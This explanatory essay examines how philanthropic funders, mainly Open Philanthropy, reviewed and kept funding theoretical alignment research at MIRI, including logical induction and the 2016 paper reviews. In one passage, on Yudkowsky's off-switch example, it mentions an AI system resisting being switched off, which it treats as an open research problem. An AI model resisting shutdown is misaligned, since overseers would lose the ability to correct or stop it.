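# Concentrated funding and missing peer review in theoretical alignment research

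## What is theoretical alignment research, and who decided whether it continued?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Most researchers in the field train models, test them or study their internal workings. Theoretical alignment research instead relies mainly on mathematics and conceptual argument. It usually produces definitions, theorems, or proofs that earlier definitions fail. A research group tends to work on one connected set of problems (an agenda) for years because it believes that solving them would eventually help with alignment.

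For two decades, a few philanthropic funders paid for most theoretical alignment research, and much of it was never reviewed by a journal or a grant panel. The funders' staff and advisers, many of whom knew the researchers, decided which agendas continued.

### A probability for an unproved statement

A computer could check, for example, whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not run the computation still has to assign a probability to this, and one in ten seems right.

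Standard probability theory does not allow that answer. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit really is a 7, the claim is a mathematical truth, which follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory describes a reasoner who, unlike any real one, already knows every consequence of what it knows.

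An AI system would face this situation constantly. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every lever in the box and still not know where the ball will land, because working it out takes too long. An AI system is in the same position when it considers what a piece of software will do or what its own plan will lead to. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that such reasoning needs a theory before anyone can trust it.

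Garrabrant and colleagues offered a partial solution modeled on a stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability. A slow theorem-prover outputs new theorems day by day. The traders are all the strategies a computer can generate in polynomial time, meaning the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains do not. The prices are a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits the market.

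That condition has several consequences. If a sentence and its negation together cost much less than $1, a trader can buy both and profit without knowing what the sentence means, so prices have to be logically consistent. If a price swings up and down forever, a trader can buy low and sell high, so prices have to settle. If the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 90 cents for digits that no efficient method can predict, a trader can get rich by selling, so the price for late digits must approach 10 cents. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the condition. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing collection of traders and searches for prices at which the combination makes almost no profit.

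### Why the results are hard to check

Any competent logician can check the proofs, but it is harder to judge whether the condition is the right one and whether meeting it helps anyone build a safe machine.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the condition is right, because nobody knows what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers therefore list properties that a good reasoner ought to have and look for a theory that achieves many of them. Their own theory achieves many but does not settle how to achieve others, such as directing effort at the questions that matter for a decision. A reader who cares most about those unsettled properties can accept every theorem and still be unimpressed.

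Experiments don't help much, because the guarantees hold in the limit. The paper includes a proof that no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to assign a high probability to each provable sentence. So if someone ran one for a year and it still didn't assign a high probability to some theorem, that wouldn't show it had failed. There is no product to judge either, since the paper describes logical inductors as "not intended for practical use". It compares them to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out but whose basic idea (consult many experts, reward the accurate ones) is common in machine learning.

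The payoff from this research depends on AI systems that did not exist when funders had to decide whether to support it. Soares and Fallenstein defend the research by analogy with chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves. The full tree is far too large to build, but without the idea it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess heuristic. Soares and Fallenstein want similar foundations for general intelligence, and want them early, because mistakes in a very capable system could be catastrophic. They concede that application came before theory in many fields, so their argument rests on a claim about safety-critical work in particular, which one successful analogy cannot establish.

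Supporters have not even agreed on what success would look like. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, collected the arguments for this line of research and found four:

- The work has some incidental use for safety, with no claim that it beats other research.
- It makes researchers less confused about what agents are, even if no finished theory ever appears.
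- It will yield a theory precise enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up.
- It will yield a theory precise enough to predict how an arbitrary AI system will behave.

Logical induction does fairly well by the first two standards and falls far short of the last. A funder had to choose among these standards before it could judge whether the work was going well, and its judgment depended heavily on that choice.

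Theoretical work can be easier to check than this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also began with the question of how confident to be in unproved mathematical statements. Its *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. But ARC is mainly interested in neural networks, where estimates can be checked independently. It has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for estimating how simple networks with random weights behave. People outside ARC can score an entry by comparing its estimates with the results of running the networks on many random inputs. The contest doesn't test whether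 better estimates will make a powerful AI system safer, and that question remains as open as it was for MIRI's theorems.

### The agendas and the funders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the research groups. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and, by Open Philanthropy's account, spent several years mainly explaining and publicising the risks. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. Its agenda, agent foundations, covers idealised reasoning and decision-making, including how an agent should reason about itself and about unproved mathematics. In 2016 its annual budget was about $2 million, and it worked outside mainstream academia.

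ARC is a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded to work on formal explanations of what neural networks do. He had earlier been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, meaning a researcher the funder consulted regularly rather than an outsider commissioned to review one paper. He returned as ARC's executive director in 2026 and calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

Two smaller agendas have also run for years. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AI systems people would want. In his work on natural abstractions, John Wentworth asks why different minds might arrive at the same concepts, and whether one mind's concepts can be translated into another's.

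Open Philanthropy made some of the largest grants in the field. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after most of the decisions relevant here.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises donors, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on where to give. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and regrants them. Both have supported theoretical work, and a group that Open Philanthropy turned down could apply to them, although the field never had many funders.

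### Which kind of review was missing

"Peer review" refers to two procedures that people often confuse. In panel review, which most public science agencies use, several outside experts assess a proposal before a funder awards money. In publication review, referees assess a finished paper for a journal or conference. A referee can confirm that a theorem is correct and new without considering whether its author should get another three years of salary.

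Panel review was rare, and no standing body of outside experts scored these agendas against one another before they were funded. In the best-known exception, Open Philanthropy commissioned reports from eight academics for its 2016 review of MIRI, alongside reports from its own advisers. Peer review before publication was patchy. MIRI's Benya Fallenstein, for example, published a paper with Ramana Kumar in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving, but MIRI released the agenda behind such papers as its own technical report. In 2022, Rice and Manheim judged that no neighboring academic discipline had fully evaluated this work.

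The funders may have had expert advice, and a review panel might not have fixed the problem. Open Philanthropy reported that few people clearly had the background to judge MIRI's research, which did not always fall within an academic subfield. A conventional panel would have had to recruit from those same few people or from people less familiar with the subject.

The timing of a decision also matters. When a funder makes a first grant, it has little to go on besides the people and the problem. When it later decides whether to renew, enlarge, cut or end the support, it can compare the results with what it hoped for. These continuation decisions are therefore the better place to look for poor judgement. They are also harder to make coolly, because people may lose their jobs if the funder refuses, and the funder has its own earlier choice to defend.

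### A simple model of the decision

Continuation decisions can go wrong in more than one way, and a small model keeps the ways apart. Suppose that a reviewer's score for an agenda has three parts:

score = true value + shared bias + individual noise

True value is what the work is worth. Shared bias is an error that all the reviewers make, perhaps because they like the researchers or belong to a school of thought that overrates the problem. Individual noise is whatever makes one reviewer's score differ from another's, such as taste, background or time spent on the proofs. The funder averages the scores and continues the agenda if the average passes a threshold.

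Three definitions go with the model.

- A decision is **lenient** if it continues work that fails the funder's own stated test. A favourable shared bias does this, and so does a working threshold below the stated one.
- A decision is **arbitrary** if it would change when the funder swapped its reviewers for equally qualified ones. Noise does this, above all when the agenda lies near the threshold.
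- Decisions are **informed** to the extent that they track the real value of the work, which requires a strong link between score and true value.

The numbers in the table are invented. A funder has said it will continue agendas worth at least 6, and it uses 6 as its threshold. The friendly panel has a shared bias of +2 and very little noise. The two noisy panels have no shared bias, and their reviewers are equally qualified.

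| Agenda | True value | Friendly panel | Noisy panel 1 | Noisy panel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.1, stop | 2.4, stop | 0.2, stop |
| B | 3 | 4.8, stop | 6.5, continue | 2.1, stop |
| C | 5 | 7.2, continue | 3.9, stop | 6.3, continue |
| D | 7 | 8.9, continue | 5.2, stop | 8.4, continue |

The friendly panel is both informed and lenient. It ranks the four agendas perfectly, and its scores have a correlation of almost 1 with the true values, but it continues agenda C, which is worth 5 and fails the test. The decision isn't arbitrary, because a second friendly panel would do the same. An unbiased panel with a secret threshold of 4 would also have continued C and D.

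The first noisy panel continues B and stops D, the best of the four agendas, and its scores correlate with true value at only about 0.43. The second noisy panel reverses three of those four decisions and, by chance, makes exactly the same decisions as the friendly panel. A reader therefore cannot tell from a list of the continued agendas alone whether bias or noise produced it, and a single undeserved renewal is weak evidence of leniency.

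Noise and shared bias also need different remedies. Averaging over *n* independent reviewers divides the typical size of the noise by √*n*, so four reviewers halve it. Averaging does not reduce shared bias, and ten more reviewers from the same circle would only make the funder more confident in the same mistake. Reducing shared bias takes reviewers or rival funders with different sympathies, who may know the work less well and so add more noise.

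The model understates the harm bias can do, because it adds the same number of points to every agenda, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Favouritism is rarely so even. If reviewers gave 4 extra points to agenda B alone, because they knew its authors, B would score 7 before any noise, level with D and ahead of C. That kind of leniency also makes decisions less informed.

A low bar can be reasonable. A funder who expects most agendas to fail and one to matter enormously has good reason to tolerate many failures, and Open Philanthropy made a version of this argument for supporting MIRI. A funder is lenient when its decision is less strict than its stated test, so a funder who announces a low bar in advance and then applies it isn't being lenient.

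The three properties also show up in different evidence. Leniency shows when a funder's written test, assessment and decision are inconsistent with each other. Arbitrariness shows in how much qualified reviewers disagree about the same work. Nobody observes true value, so later use by other researchers is a rough substitute. For work meant for AI systems that don't exist yet, a lack of use so far is only weak evidence that the work has no value.

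## How did Open Philanthropy review MIRI's research in 2016?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It asked twelve people to assess MIRI's recent work, and concluded from their reviews that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that the research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it could fund. It then gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. Open Philanthropy published its reasons and nine of the reviews. MIRI published a reply, along with forecasts it had made before the reviews came in, so outsiders can follow this decision more closely than almost any other in the field.

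### Who reviewed what

MIRI submitted five papers or results that it considered noteworthy from the previous eighteen months. The selection favored work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the next researcher MIRI hired would contribute much. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano might have worked on, since he had become one of its technical advisers.

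The other three advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whose names it kept secret. Nick Beckstead, the program officer who led the investigation, explained how the work was divided in an email that Nate Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. The academics would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard the results were to obtain, and how much they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing time. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, setting aside whether the agenda was good, and then how useful further work of this kind would be for addressing AI risk.

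This is a sensible way to divide the work, since a computer scientist can tell whether a theorem is new without having any view on AI risk. But Open Philanthropy therefore asked none of the eight outsiders about relevance to AI risk, one of its two main questions. The advisers were also hardly neutral about which problems deserved attention. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant. That paper proposes safety research much closer to ordinary machine learning, though this doesn't show the advisers were unfair to MIRI.

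| Result | Academic reviews | Reviews by advisers or staff | Reviews published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem provers that reason about themselves | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Vanessa Kosoy's draft on "optimal predictors" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Consistent probabilities for unproved statements | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting very long computations | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction, not yet written up | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Open Philanthropy counted eight academic reviewers, but the academic reviews add up to only seven, and it didn't explain the difference. Only three of the four advisers agreed to have their reviews published, so two of the advisers' six reviews of the finished papers weren't published.

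Logical induction received the least thorough review, although MIRI thought more highly of it than of its older work. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential, so no academic saw it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, another program officer, heard a presentation of the result and reviewed the presentation.

### The theorem-prover paper

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) explains its purpose with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a newer version. The simplest safe rule is to accept a new version only if it comes with a proof of its safety and keeps the old proof checker. If a new version may also change the checker, the current system has to trust proofs that a different program will accept later. That trust requires a principle of the form "if this statement has a proof,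 then it is true". Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove this principle about its own proofs.

Fallenstein and Kumar got around the obstacle by using a stronger system to justify trust in a weaker one. They worked in HOL, a family of programs for checking mathematical proofs, and built a model of HOL's logic inside HOL. By a stronger system, they meant one that assumes the existence of a greater number of enormous infinite sets, nested one inside another. A system that assumes *t* + 1 of these sets can justify trust in a proof that assumes only *t*.

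Now suppose that every new version must come with a proof of this statement, for every number *t*:

*If* t *nested sets exist, this version stays safe through* t *updates.*

The current version assumes that *t* + 1 sets exist and concludes that its successor will stay safe through *t* further updates. The switch to the successor is also an update, so the current version stays safe through *t* + 1. This is the same statement with *t* + 1 in place of *t*, so each extra update requires one extra set, and the successor can repeat the argument. The argument assumes that such sets exist in any finite number, and somebody also has to verify the first version's ordinary behaviour directly.

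According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein wanted working software because theory alone could mislead researchers about where the engineering difficulties lie. She and Kumar ran into difficulties that the earlier theory had not made obvious.

The one academic who reviewed this paper liked it a great deal. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the reviewer describes it as the first demonstration, as far as they knew, of an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose proof checker. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin a project like this immediately, though one of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year. But they noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that Fallenstein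 and Kumar did not seem to have built a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which the application would need. The reviewer also warned that the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict, but recommended supporting the follow-up work.

Two advisers' reviews of the paper are public, and both said they weren't well qualified to judge its technical merit. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and thought that even if they did reason by proving theorems, there were probably easier ways around the problem, such as dividing a system into modules and letting it improve them one at a time. The other adviser also doubted that the problem would arise in practice, but thought the work was about as promising as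 other safety proposals.

Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found it didn't help. He also argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that can't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. This is a fair answer to the claim that heuristics make the problem disappear, but it doesn't show that anyone needed to solve the problem in 2015. Soares conceded there were good reasons to think it could wait.

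### *Inductive Coherence*

No algorithm can output a fully consistent set of probabilities for all statements of arithmetic. Abram Demski had earlier proposed looking for algorithms that approach consistency by revising their probabilities forever. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, adds a condition on how the probabilities behave during this revision and presents an algorithm that meets it. Soares summarizes the method as respecting logical relationships between claims before anyone knows which are true.

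The first academic reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct and the paper clear, but didn't find the results particularly interesting:

- The reviewer saw no reason why these were the right conditions to impose.
- The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, meaning that it grows like 2 raised to a power that itself grows exponentially.
- Someone who had to act on an early estimate would have no idea how close it was to the final one.

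This reviewer had also looked at two or three other MIRI papers, not very carefully, and reacted in much the same way. The reviewer thought MIRI's researchers were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about their general research area.

The second academic considered the approach logically defensible but was "not extremely impressed", and said others might feel differently. This reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones didn't.

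The adviser whose review is public thought the paper better written than most conference submissions. But its guarantees concern what a system would eventually believe, and a real system has to act before then, when it could still be certain of something it hadn't proved. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training algorithm's known tendency to overestimate the value of actions. The adviser also thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result.

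Soares conceded that the lack of examples was a weakness. He defended the absurdly slow algorithm as progress, because earlier theories of ideal reasoning describe things that no computer can calculate at all. How satisfying readers find that answer depends on whether they think ideal reasoning is the right place to start, and the academics mostly weren't reading the paper that way.

### The online-learning paper

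*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a learner that sees the results of small computations and has to predict the results of large ones. The learner can consult a collection of forecasters and tries to work out which to trust. This is difficult because the answers arrive later and later, and a long delay can make a bad forecaster look good.

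They illustrate this with fair coins. The learner has to predict the first coin once before seeing the result, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. The right forecast is always 50%. If the penalty for a forecast is its squared error, a forecaster who always says 50% loses a quarter of a point per prediction. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses nothing on heads and a full point on tails.

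Suppose the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads. The gambler has been wrong about three coins out of four but has lost only 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 points. The cautious forecaster has lost a quarter of 1,111, or about 278. A learner that ranks forecasters by their total losses would now follow the gambler. If the next coin lands tails, the gambler loses 10,000 points and the ranking flips, and it keeps flipping forever.

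Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor propose to fix this problem by comparing two forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that the answer to one arrives before the next begins. Each coin then counts at most once. They claim to prove that an algorithm built on this idea eventually matches an ideal forecaster on any series of questions, if the ideal forecaster is already in the algorithm's collection. They say that the algorithm isn't practical and that their bounds on how long it takes are very weak.

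The reviewers found this paper unexciting, and one academic also reported several problems in the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depends, writing that "the validity of the results cannot be established". For example, the proof applies a probability bound to a random number, but the bound holds only for a number fixed in advance. The reviewer suspected that considerable effort could repair the proof, and thought an expert could replicate the results in a couple of weeks, or a month or two with a formally correct write-up. The reviewer also found it nearly self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power, since the question arises only because computing power is limited.

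The other academic wasn't convinced that all the arguments were rigorous either, thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, and didn't expect them to lead to significant future work. The adviser whose review is public found the technical quality reasonable but saw little novelty.

Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications that supported two of the disputed steps, and MIRI added them to the paper. The published reviews predate these clarifications, so they don't show whether the proof was fixed. Soares objected more strongly when the first academic accused them of ignoring a standard algorithm, because the coin example was meant to show how that algorithm fails. He agreed with nearly everything in the second academic's review.

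His main defence was that the two papers on logical uncertainty mattered as a pair. One contains a method for respecting logical relationships and the other a method for learning patterns, such as how often a 7 appears among digits. The simple versions of the two methods were incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor does both. The papers therefore contributed to a later result, contrary to what the second academic expected. The academics could hardly have known this, because they reviewed the papers separately and the combined result was still secret.

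### What Open Philanthropy concluded

After the reviews came in, Beckstead, Dewey, executive director Holden Karnofsky and the technical advisers met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of MIRI's research. The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk. The strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy called its verdict on relevance particularly tentative, because some advisers thought versions of the research could be quite valuable if pursued effectively.

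Open Philanthropy summarised the progress in the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It made an exception for the theorem-prover paper and noted that Kosoy's draft had received very mixed reviews. This summary is more favourable to the online-learning paper than either academic was, and it leaves out the gaps in the proof.

Open Philanthropy also asked the advisers how much work the papers represented overall. According to its summary of that conversation, an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced the same output in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

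The comparison is a rough impression from a discussion, and it covers a handful of selected results rather than everything MIRI did in those eighteen months. The academics' own time estimates are at least compatible with it. They estimated under a year of combined work for the theorem-prover paper and anywhere from a day to two months for the online-learning paper, although the first figure is for rare experts, and a student might never have finished. Neither academic estimated how long *Inductive Coherence* would take.

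### Soares's forecasts

Before sending the papers out, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews. He also invited MIRI to say if the exercise looked like a waste of time, and to propose something better. Soares replied with probabilities he described as hasty and probably unstable. The table shows his forecasts of the academics' reviews.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the academics thought |
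|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-prover paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, very favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviews, both unexcited |
| Online-learning paper | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviews, both negative |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | "Very mixed", unpublished |

MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and said they mostly matched these low-confidence predictions. Soares did foresee the general tone and some of the specific complaints, such as that the online-learning paper ignored obvious simplifications. He gave the advisers a 15% to 20% chance of rating the theorem-prover paper or *Inductive Coherence* "good" for importance to AI risk, and none of the published adviser reviews went higher than "fairly typical".

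He got two important things wrong. He expected most academics not to understand the theorem-prover paper, but the only academic who reviewed it understood it well and admired it. He also wrote that serious technical flaws would surprise him, but one reviewer found what looked like serious flaws in the online-learning paper.

The first mistake hurt Soares's result considerably in a rough calculation that grades the five published academic reviews as one "good", two "meh" and two "bad" and treats them as independent. His forecasts gave that exact pattern a probability of about 0.44%, while someone who knew nothing and gave each grade a one-third chance every time would have given it 0.41%. Without the theorem-prover review, Soares's probability would have been more than three times the know-nothing forecaster's. "Mostly in line" is a generous description, though five reviews are too few to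 say much about his calibration and some of the grades are debatable.

MIRI also submitted *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which a leading AI conference accepted that year. Soares gave it a better than 40% chance of a "good" from an academic, the best forecast for any of the papers, but it isn't in the table because Open Philanthropy didn't review it. Open Philanthropy had said that the paper didn't meet its other criteria, possibly because of conflicts of interest, since the paper builds on a tool that two MIRI researchers had introduced with Christiano. MIRI staff complained afterwards that this was the only paper in their submission that they had written with academic publication in mind. Their complaint has some force, because leaving the paper out probably made MIRI look weaker to academics, though including it would have done little to change the advisers' doubts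 about relevance.

### Should useful results look simple?

MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, a funder learns very little from an unimpressed reviewer. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of reviewers would be unimpressed if MIRI had made real progress and 90% if it had not. An unimpressed reviewer should then lower a funder's odds that MIRI made progress by only about 11% (0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89), while an impressed one should double them (0.2/0.1 = 2).

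Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave a reason for expecting this in an email that Soares reproduced. He thought the techniques people eventually use to make AI safe would have very simple cores that take three paragraphs to explain. A reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." In Yudkowsky's view, the hard part is noticing that there is a problem and stating it clearly.

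Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. Many people notice that an AI system might resist being switched off but don't develop the problem further. Stuart Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. Yudkowsky thought this proposal failed completely but turned a vague worry into an open problem that others could work on. By contrast, he thought difficult proofs were often a sign that MIRI was "flailing around" in a subject it didn't yet understand.

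The argument has some merit, because people routinely underestimate how hard it was to think of an idea once they have heard it, and the academic who said "a day or two" had already read the solution. But it is also convenient for MIRI. Shallow work looks simple too, and a funder who accepted the argument without a further test could never turn down a simple paper.

Some evidence could count against the view that the work's value is real but hard to see. Open Philanthropy could have given a few good graduate students the problem without the paper. If they had quickly come up with the same idea, it would have been hard to maintain that the idea only looked obvious in hindsight. If the view is right, people should also warm to the work after long study, but Dewey spent about 100 hours on the agenda and Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced. Some of the simple ideas should also eventually prove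 useful to other people. Soares expected MIRI's choice of problems to become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving them or failing to.

The argument also weakens MIRI's most favorable review. If difficulty is often a sign of confusion, saying that only 20 people could have started the theorem-prover project isn't much of a recommendation.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

The first reason Open Philanthropy gave for funding MIRI was that its unfavorable assessment of the papers might be wrong. MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did, and qualified judges were hard to find. If the research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, particularly since traditional funders were unlikely to provide it.

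Open Philanthropy also expected a grant to bring more technical people into a neglected field, mostly without drawing them away from more valuable work. It valued MIRI's unusual pessimism because it thought someone should study how standard approaches could go wrong. MIRI had also recently started a second agenda, closer to machine learning, which the review had barely covered because there was so little work to assess.

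Other reasons for the grant concerned what MIRI had already done. It had been writing about how to give AI systems the right goals since at least 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had also helped to start other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review, though Open Philanthropy said this alone would not have justified the full amount.

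Much of this case, such as what MIRI did in 2001, did not depend on the reviews of the five results. The reviews mattered mainly for the size of the grant, because Open Philanthropy's doubts about agent foundations were its main reason for rejecting $1.5 million a year. It had other reservations, including MIRI's undiplomatic communication and inexperience with machine learning.

Open Philanthropy felt that a case could be made for giving MIRI any amount between $0 and $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, because it thought that amount would best signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to meet all its funding needs. The grant was similar in size to what it expected to give strong academic groups in the field, although it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. It said there was a strong chance that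 it would renew the grant after a year, and that after two years it would probably want a stronger case for funding MIRI.

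## Were the renewals of MIRI's funding lenient?

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017, 2019 and 2020. By the last grant it was paying MIRI almost three times the yearly amount it had refused in 2016, although its published opinion of the research had barely changed. A renewal is lenient only if it falls short of the test the funder had set, and Open Philanthropy had set a fairly loose one, so the renewals may be less lenient than they look.

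### What MIRI had to show

In 2016 Open Philanthropy attached no conditions to a renewal after one year. It planned a more thorough reassessment after two years, and expected that MIRI would then need at least one of the following:

- a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, which also had to be easier to evaluate
- impressive results from the newer machine-learning agenda
- new positive impact of some other kind

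Elsewhere in the same write-up it was stricter. It said it was unlikely to keep renewing two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable, which seems to rule out a renewal based only on, say, MIRI's workshops. It also said it would probably increase its support if a strong argument emerged that the work was relevant and of high technical quality.

These conditions are easy to meet because Open Philanthropy hedged all of them with words like "likely", and almost anything good MIRI did could count as impact of some other kind. But they do require something new, so if Open Philanthropy renewed the funding after two years for the same reasons it had given in 2016, it was lenient by its own standard.

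| Award | Amount | Term | Average per year | Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | About a quarter |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | About half (its aim) |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Not stated |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | About 60%, with money left from 2019 |

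The grants' terms overlapped, so MIRI's income from Open Philanthropy was higher than the yearly averages suggest. The 2017 and 2019 awards together came to about $2.6 million a year. MIRI (2020) calculated that the newest award and the unpaid half of the 2019 one would provide $4.38 million a year for two years. In 2016, Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he would spend no more time on fundraising if MIRI could run on $3 million to $4 million a year with two years of reserves. By 2020, Open Philanthropy's funding alone exceeded that budget.

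### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing and enlarging the grant sooner than it had expected. One was that it now worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI more strongly than it intended. In 2016 it had feared that a large grant would give that impression because it had made few others in AI safety, but by late 2017 it had made several more. This is a sensible reason to relax a limit on the size of the grant, but it is unrelated to the quality of MIRI's research.

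The other reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer, but said they were interested in AI safety and were considered outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the machine learning community in general. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, but it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

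A funder can be sceptical and still want to pay more. In an invented example, four advisers each put the chance of a huge success at 1%, and a fifth, whom the funder trusts equally, puts it at 16%. The fifth estimate raises the average from 1% to 4%, so the expected value of the work quadruples, even though the funder still thinks it will probably fail. But four-fifths of that expected value now comes from one person's opinion, and the grant looks much worse if that person is wrong.

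The 2016 conditions didn't strictly apply yet, because only about a year had passed. Open Philanthropy could have renewed at the old rate without new evidence. The increase needed more justification, and the review supplied some of it. Open Philanthropy had struggled to judge the technical quality of MIRI's output, and an outstanding machine learning researcher could help with that. The review did less to show that agent foundations was relevant to AI risk, and the advisers' continued scepticism suggests that this doubt remained.

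The length of the grant is harder to defend. The three-year grant, made in October 2017, lasted until the autumn of 2020, about two years beyond the reassessment planned for 2018. Open Philanthropy could still have reassessed MIRI on time, but MIRI would have received its $1.25 million a year whatever the outcome. Open Philanthropy had in effect waived that test because of one person's review of one result. The total was also larger than the $3 million package that Open Philanthropy had turned down a year earlier.

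### The dispute over the 2017 grant

In 2018 a philosopher of science who studies how funders choose research projects publicly criticised this grant. Open Philanthropy had explained its $500,000 grant at great length but this one, more than seven times as large, in a few paragraphs. She had written to Open Philanthropy to ask which criteria it used. It replied that it had relied largely on the expert reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's identity.

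She wanted Open Philanthropy to behave more like a public science agency. It would publish an open call specifying the problems, and a panel of experts would assess the proposed methods and the applicants' competence, partly from their publication records. It could fund two groups instead of one, or fund one group in phases and continue only if the group met milestones. It would also publish the reasons for its decisions.

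Her opponents mostly answered by appealing to hits-based giving, which Open Philanthropy had set out in 2016. A grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths has the same expected value as one that will certainly prevent 500. If a few enormous successes account for most of what philanthropy achieves, a funder should be willing to back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail. Open Philanthropy's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill.

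Open Philanthropy concluded from this that a funder looking for such successes shouldn't insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or expect to justify itself fully in writing. Such a funder should also keep the number of decision-makers small, it argued, because a compromise among many people is likely to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. In June 2017 Open Philanthropy also warned that programme officers in philanthropy often recommend the grants they can easily justify instead of the ones they think best. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has kept this philosophy and still presents its willingness to fund "weird" ideas as part of how it adds value.

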